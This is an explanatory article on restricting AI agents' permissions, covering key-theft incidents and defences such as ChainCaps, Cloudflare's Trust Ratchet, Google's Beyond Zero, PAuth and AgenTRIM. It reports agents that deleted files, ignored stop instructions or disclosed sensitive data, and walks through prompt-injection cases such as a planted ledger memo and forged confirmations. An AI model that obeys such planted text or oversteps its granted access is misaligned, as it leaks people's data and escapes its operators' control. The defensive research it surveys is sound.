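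The second key had restrictions on it and still served over a million calls. A scope usually limits the kind of request, not the number. On 16 October, attackers broke into OpenCode, a coding tool whose console manages users' keys for several AI providers, and some users received bills of more than $1,000. In Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), Seemant Sehgal of the security-testing company BreachLock recommends separate keys for each project and a spending cap set at the provider. Unlike a limit in OpenCode's console, a cap at the provider would still apply after a thief had copied the key.

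Wiz counted 14 developer platforms with incidents in October and early November, according to Infobae, and iTnews later put the number at 15. Wiz found no common flaw and not enough evidence to blame one group. Each platform held many customers' keys, which made it an attractive target.

Leaving keys with the agents is still unwise, since a central store would have kept the PocketOS token out of the agent's reach. But a leak from a central store may expose thousands of companies, rather than the one exposed by a leaked file.

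### Counting failures without counting attempts

Widely reported survey figures often measure something other than how common over-privileged AI agents are. Rubrik, which sells security products, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders in the spring of 2026. Information Age reports that 86% expected agents to outpace their own organization's security guardrails within a year. About as many said that agents took more work to oversee manually than they saved.

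Both answers are opinions, and the first is a forecast that managers could agree or disagree with whatever permissions their agents have. Rubrik also has a commercial interest in the worry it measured. Finding out how many agents have too much permission requires comparing what each agent is allowed to do with what its tasks require, which a manager can't do from memory. PocketOS would have answered such a survey wrongly in good faith, because its founder thought the token managed domains.

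Incident reports do not show how often agents fail. Crane lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agents deleted files or ignored instructions to stop, and he calls them a pattern. They may be one, but he doesn't give the number of sessions in which the agents worked normally or were blocked from doing something destructive, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from his list. In a preprint that Information Age mentions, researchers from MIT, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere gave agents access to files and email, and some of the agents disclosed sensitive information and damaged systems. This shows that such behaviour can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

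The most important missing figure is how often outside controls succeed. If the PocketOS token had worked only for domains, Railway's API would have returned an error, the agent would have done something else, and the founder would have had no incident to post about. Companies that run gateways have logs of many refusals, but a refusal might have stopped a disaster, a harmless mistake or legitimate work, and someone has to read a sample to find out which. Harmful calls that a gateway allowed are even harder to count because they look like all the other permitted calls in the log.

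## Limiting authority by task and by what has been read, since May 2026

An agent can leak a confidential file using only calls that its gateway permits, even when every tool works correctly and nobody attacks the agent. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing a summary for executives. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarizes the two together and emails the summary to a distribution list. It has permission for each step, but the email discloses salaries that the company wanted to keep internal.

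### Why a gateway needs a memory

If a gateway's policy checks each call separately, the gateway permits every sequence of individually permitted calls. So if the policy permits both the spreadsheet read and the email, the gateway also permits the read followed by the email. An administrator can block that sequence only by forbidding one of the two calls, and then the agent can't read salaries for an internal report, or can't email a harmless notice. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to per-tool rules for coding agents, which chain several tools together.

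A filter on the email's text could easily miss the leak, because a sentence like "our engineers earn 20% more than the market" doesn't repeat any figure from the spreadsheet.

A policy can do better if it takes earlier events into account. The simplest kind refers to earlier calls, as AWS's Dogwood language allows, and might forbid outside email once the agent has read a salary file. Information-flow control tracks the data instead. The system labels data when it enters, copies the label to anything made from that data, and checks the label before the data leaves. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) connects this approach to work by Denning in 1976. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one record of who gave authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. A decision needs both records. In the executive summary's example, the agent does have authority to send email,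 and the problem is entirely where the text came from.

ChainCaps is an MCP proxy that tracks data in this way. Its label is a budget, meaning the set of places where a value may still go. When a tool combines several values, the proxy calculates the budget of the result:

```text
B(output) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input 1) ∩ … ∩ B(input k)
```

Pass(tool) is the largest budget that the tool's description allows for its output. Suppose the spreadsheet's budget contains only "show to the user", while the benchmarks' budget also contains "send by email". The intersection is "show to the user", so the agent can display the summary, but the proxy blocks any attempt to email it. Further processing can shrink a budget but never enlarge it. The company can make an exception by issuing a signed token that works once, for one particular call.

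The proxy can't detect which parts of a conversation influenced what the model wrote, so ChainCaps treats all of them as influences. Once the salaries are in the model's context, the agent can't email anybody, even about an unrelated subject. The proxy wrongly blocked 45% of a set of harder harmless scenarios. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced this to 20%.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 82 tasks. Attacks succeeded 25% to 68% of the time without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and at most 4.8% with it. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks in this set. The attacks that got through used scripts and shell pipes, where the proxy could not track the data. The quality of the tool descriptions mattered more than the choice of model, because the proxy can't protect confidential data if the description doesn't mark it as confidential. In a separate test,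 the proxy blocked every attack with descriptions written by experts and 27.3% of attacks with naive ones.

*APPA* (2026) proposes a way to recover some of the work that such tracking blocks. When the agent needs to inspect untrusted material, a temporary branch of the agent reads it and returns only an answer in a fixed format. The main conversation keeps its permissions because the material never enters it. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and usefulness ranged from 64.2% to 91%. At the lower end, a lot of work was left unfinished, though some of it might have failed without the protection too.

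*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) describes FlowSeal, which records protected data as the agent reads it and checks the destination of each outgoing message. A fixed rule allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to untrusted ones. For recipients in between, FlowSeal still relies on the judgement of a separate model, which compares the message with the protected records. The system can then tell the agent to rewrite the message or ask the data's owner for consent.

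### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Silverlock set out the Agent Access Model for the internet company Cloudflare in August 2026. The model reduces the permissions of the whole task once the agent has received something sensitive, rather than tracing individual values. A task here is one run with one purpose, including all the sub-agents and parallel branches working on it.

Somebody writes a template for each kind of task in advance. When a run starts, the system intersects the template T with the permissions of whoever started the run (U) and those of the agent service (A). The data's owner and the company can restrict the result further, which gives

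```text
C₀ = T ∩ U ∩ A ∩ R
```

where R is whatever their policies allow. C₀ is the capability ceiling, the most this run may do. The template is the main addition to ordinary delegation. It also restrains MCP's habit of letting a client respond to a refusal by requesting more scopes, because any new scope has to fall within the ceiling.

Silverlock's "Trust Ratchet" makes the limit depend on events during the run. The policy lists these events in advance, with the permissions that each one removes. If event n removes the set Xₙ, then

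```text
Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ \ Xₙ
```

so the set can only shrink. Even a human approver can't restore a removed permission during the run. More authority requires a new task.

Silverlock's main example is a finance agent that runs every night. It collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares the report with two ledgers, and posts a short summary to a finance channel. It can also contact vendor support about certain exceptions. These are its permissions before and after it collects the report:

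| Operation | At the start | After the report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the processor's report | Allowed | Removed |
| Read the two ledgers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Contact vendor support | Allowed | Removed |
| Post a structured summary to the finance channel | Allowed | Allowed |

At the start, the system fixes this ceiling for ten minutes and issues a short-lived token bound to a key that the harness holds. The agent then requests the report, which the policy classifies as protected. Several branches of the task may be running by now, on different machines, so the system closes the exits in a careful order:

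1. The harness receives the report but keeps it away from the model.
2. A central store records a new version of the task's permissions. It handles one update at a time, so parallel branches can't overwrite each other's restrictions.
3. Every enforcement point stops using the old version and clears the decisions it had cached. Harnesses cancel or drain old work, and the network closes or re-checks open connections.
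4. Each enforcement point confirms that it has the new version.
5. The harness gives the report to the model once all the confirmations have arrived. If one is missing or late, the model never gets the report.

One branch may be about to contact support while another collects the report. If the harness released the report immediately, the first branch might read it from shared memory and send it out before the network had the new rules. If the harness waits until those rules have closed the exits, anything the first branch has already sent can't contain the report.

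The agent now reads the ledgers, one of which contains a planted memo telling it to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries, the harness blocks the call because the support operation is no longer in the set. The network also blocks any direct connection to the same destination. The finance channel is still open, but the agent can't write freely to it. A trusted program checks the result, stores it, and gives the agent an identifier, which is all the posting tool accepts. The stored result has fields for a status and some totals, but none for free text.

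The example also shows how the restriction can hinder legitimate work. The agent loses access to vendor support before it has read the report, so it can't report an exception it finds by comparing the report with the ledgers. The finance team would need a second task for that. Any protected data passed to the second task would normally carry the same restriction, unless an authorized step first lowered its classification. A legitimate support case therefore requires almost as many extra steps as the ratchet imposes on an attacker. Those steps may be acceptable for account histories, but a company would want to know how often legitimate cases need them before setting up a hundred templates.

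Silverlock acknowledges that the design can still leak data through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, an output format that allows too much, or a route that the checks don't cover. The design also assumes that each task acts under one authority. An agent that serves a whole team might summarize a document that Alice is allowed to read, then draw on it when answering Bob, who is not. The safe options are to separate their work or limit the agent to what both are allowed to see, but either makes a shared assistant less useful. According to Silverlock, no known widely deployed system solves this problem from end to end.

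### Google's Beyond Zero

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) presents a different plan, which Google introduced in May as the successor to BeyondCorp. Like Cloudflare's model, it makes a decision for each action and resource. Fixed rules set a minimum that always applies, and an AI reasoning engine then evaluates the circumstances and returns allow, deny or challenge. A challenge might require an explanation, a touch of a security key, or a manager's approval.

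The engine needs a lot of information about the company. AI models process personnel records, project assignments and documents, and turn them into attributes, such as which customers' data an employee is currently working with. Google does most of this in advance because running a model's reasoning during an ordinary request would take too long. A slower analysis covers longer stretches of activity and can cut off a user's access if it finds something suspicious.

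In the paper's example, an agent called SalesGenie may read sales reports but requests a confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp would allow this because the user and the agent both have valid identities. Beyond Zero's engine also uses two other facts: the user handles financial-services accounts in the Northeast, and usually only the strategy and finance teams open this document. A policy says that highly confidential data requires a matching work assignment, so the user has to confirm the request and then get approval from the team that owns the document. The user fails to do so, the slower analysis checks the user's other recent activity, and the system cuts off access.

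The rule that triggers the challenges is an ordinary one that Cedar could express without any AI: "highly confidential documents require a matching assignment." The AI mostly supplies the facts the rule needs, namely how sensitive the document is and what the user is working on. A wrong label can therefore produce a wrong decision even when the rule is correct.

### Fixed restrictions and AI judgement

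Before any agent runs, an operator can list and test every permission that a Trust Ratchet event removes. This isn't possible with a reasoning engine, because its answer may change with a new model or a new entry in the user's history. A Hacker News commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* calls non-deterministic access controls "a terrible idea". This seems too harsh if the engine only adds refusals and challenges, as a guardrail score does in a forbid policy. But Valente and Zalewski also imagine the engine dropping a security-key check for a user who looks low-risk, where a mistake would remove a protection.

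Both designs will refuse some legitimate work. Silverlock expects the ratchet to block harmless actions along with harmful ones, especially while the classifications are coarse. Beyond Zero can prompt for more evidence before it refuses, which suits an employee at a desk better than the reconciliation agent, which runs at night with nobody there to touch a security key. Frequent prompts would also cause the approval fatigue that AWS warns about. Silverlock's example is Windows User Account Control, which prompted for confirmation so often that users learned to click through.

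Cost is harder to compare because neither company has published figures. Cloudflare's model needs a template for each kind of task, a classification for each source of data, and enforcement points that can quickly synchronize on a new version, since a slow one delays the agent. Google's model needs much of the same classification, plus personnel and project data, a large store of activity logs, and the computing power to run models over all of it. Google says it has to authorize tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second, which gives it both the need and the budget for such a system. InfoQ reports that Narraway, a security manager at the design-software company Canva, advises ordinary companies not to try to be Google.

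An attacker's text is probably a bigger threat to the reasoning engine than to the ratchet. Beyond Zero treats an agent's prompts and plans as evidence of what the user and the agent intend, but a stranger's comment or email can change an agent's plan. Silverlock makes this objection to inferred intent in general. The ratchet reacts to declared events, such as a read from a protected source, and no text can restore authority that an event has removed. An attacker could still persuade an agent to read something protected early on so that it can't finish its job, but this is much less serious than a leak.

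A company can use both. Silverlock suggests putting the reasoning engine inside the capability ceiling, where it would have fewer possible actions to judge and a wrong answer could do less damage.

### Who decides what "least" means

All of this depends on someone knowing which permissions a task needs. With Cloudflare's templates, a person decides once for each kind of task, so the company needs one policy for nightly reconciliation rather than a new one each night. This works for routine jobs but not for a developer who asks an agent for something new every ten minutes.

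Cloudflare's model also uses its logs to propose changes to the templates. If many successful runs never used a permission, the system suggests removing it. If runs keep failing when an action is refused, the system may suggest allowing it. A person reviews each suggestion, and the changes apply only to later runs. Silverlock is right to include the review, because an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

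*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PAuth in March, which derives the permission from the user's own words. If the user says to pay $100, PAuth authorizes only that payment, even if the spending limit is $500.

Take their example of a user who wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text of the request, and Citi and Chase each receive it. A language model at Chase translates it into a short program, and ordinary code extracts the part that concerns Chase. In simplified form, Chase expects this:

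```text
balance = Citi.getBalance(me)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from: me, to: my Citi card, amount: balance / 4)
```

The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1200 in a signed "envelope", which also records the call that produced the number. The agent passes the envelope to Chase but can't alter it. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1200 is more than 1000, and calculates that the payment should be $300. It accepts a transfer of $300 to the Citi card. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay someone called John, Chase asks the user for approval. These checks work even if an attacker controls the agent completely, because Chase relies only on the user's signed text and Citi's signed number.

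Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. PAuth stopped all 634 calls, meaning that it would have asked the user about them. It also authorized all 100 tasks without asking, but only after the researchers had rewritten them to remove anything vague. With the original wording, it authorized 71. One of the original banking tasks asks the agent to update next month's rent payment, while the rewritten version specifies the amount, which people often rely on an agent to look up.

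If the user doesn't have a value the request needs, the agent can look it up, rewrite the request with the new value highlighted, and ask the user to sign it. But a manipulated agent could highlight the attacker's account number, and the protection would then depend on the user noticing. Sharma and colleagues assume that users review every task carefully and that each service's model translates the request correctly. Four models made no mistakes on the tasks tested, at a cost of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, although the researchers concede that these tasks were favourable. The design also reduces privacy, because each service receives the full text of the request, including the parts that concern other services.

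AgenTRIM decides again at every step. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, first run the agent in a test environment to find out which tools it really has and what each one does. They then label tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. At each step, the agent proposes some calls, and AgenTRIM chooses which tools to make available:

- If all the proposed tools are low-risk, the agent gets every low-risk tool.
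- If all are high-risk, it gets only the ones it proposed.
- If the proposal is mixed, it gets the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

Under these rules, the filter doesn't stop an agent that proposes only `send_money` from getting that tool. Protection then depends on the next component, a language model that judges each high-risk call. The judge receives a summary of the task's progress instead of the agent's reasoning. Another model writes this summary partly from the tools' output, some of which an attacker may have written, so an attacker can still influence the judge, though less easily than the agent.

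On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM reduced successful attacks to a low level, and the agent completed more of its normal tasks than it did without protection. Betser and colleagues report a better balance between security and task completion than several other defences, including Progent, but they took those defences' results from their original papers, so small differences are weak evidence. AgenTRIM took about 1.85 times as long as the unprotected agent and cost about twice as much.

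Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, leave the model out of the decision. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, describes each tool by what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is, and what has to be true before the agent may use it. A search program then looks for the best sequence of tools from the current state to the goal, and the agent sees only the tools for the next step. The program picks the sequence with the lowest score:

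```text
score = number of steps + λ × total risk
```

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. With the default λ of 2, a single high-risk step scores 9, so the program chooses a low-risk route instead if one exists with eight steps or fewer. A high-risk tool also stays hidden until a trusted source has confirmed its condition. An agent that only has to summarize an email is never shown `send_email`.

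Iyer and Babu tried this on seven models, with 240 attacks on each. The attacker's chosen tool ran in 25% of trials on every model when the filter considered only whether a tool was useful, and never ran with risk-aware gating. When the researchers let the injected text forge the confirmations, the rate in their simulated agent returned to 25%. The rate was the same on every model because 20 of the 80 tasks offered a dangerous shortcut. The researchers wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, so the result confirms that the logic works but is weak evidence of how often it would help in practice.

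In Iyer and Babu's email example, the agent's task is to reply to Dana's message about a budget. `send_email` becomes available after the agent has read the message, because reading it confirms the recipient. Reading it also exposes the model to any instructions hidden in the message. The Trust Ratchet would be more likely to remove outside destinations at that point than to add one. Iyer and Babu don't claim to prevent misuse of a tool once it is available, so an injected instruction could still change the address on the reply. PAuth would catch the new address if the user had named the recipient. None of these methods covers the whole problem, but their gaps differ enough that combining them makes sense.

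### What companies actually run

Most of these systems exist as papers and prototypes. Cloudflare's model is a reference architecture, not a product. Silverlock describes the controls for a single user as buildable today with existing standards for identity and delegation. No standard exists for the Trust Ratchet, or for the shared record of permissions and events that would let a harness and a network proxy from different suppliers stay synchronized.

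Google has gone further, at least internally. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) wrote in *Going Beyond Zero* on 27 July that "early internal prototypes and deployments" were improving the detection of access abuse and the protection of intellectual property. They gave no error rates and promised more papers. According to InfoQ, Narraway thinks Google hasn't built all the components yet. Other companies would also need their software suppliers to let them apply an outside policy to individual actions, and many suppliers don't.

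The information-flow designs have had little effect on popular agents so far. CaMeL, a well-known 2025 design, separates the agent's plan from the data it reads, so that outside text can't change the plan. According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, nobody has built a version fit for production, and Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI have not adopted designs of this kind. Sophos sells security products and recommends outside controls instead, so it has some interest in making this claim. PAuth is slightly easier to adopt, since a company could run it in a proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and forwards authorized calls to services that don't support it. The company would then have to trust that proxy completely. Dogwood is an exception to this lack of adoption, since AgentCore already supports it.

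*PACE* (2026), from October, proposes enforcing an agent's capabilities in a way that takes into account where its data came from. Another October paper, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), examines whether an agent chooses better when it can see how much power each tool has. It also mentions Ajar, a project that measures how much privilege a defence leaves open. That measure would be useful for all the systems here because their results mostly count successful attacks, and a defence can stop every attack in a fixed set while leaving the agent with dangerous permissions that the set doesn't test.
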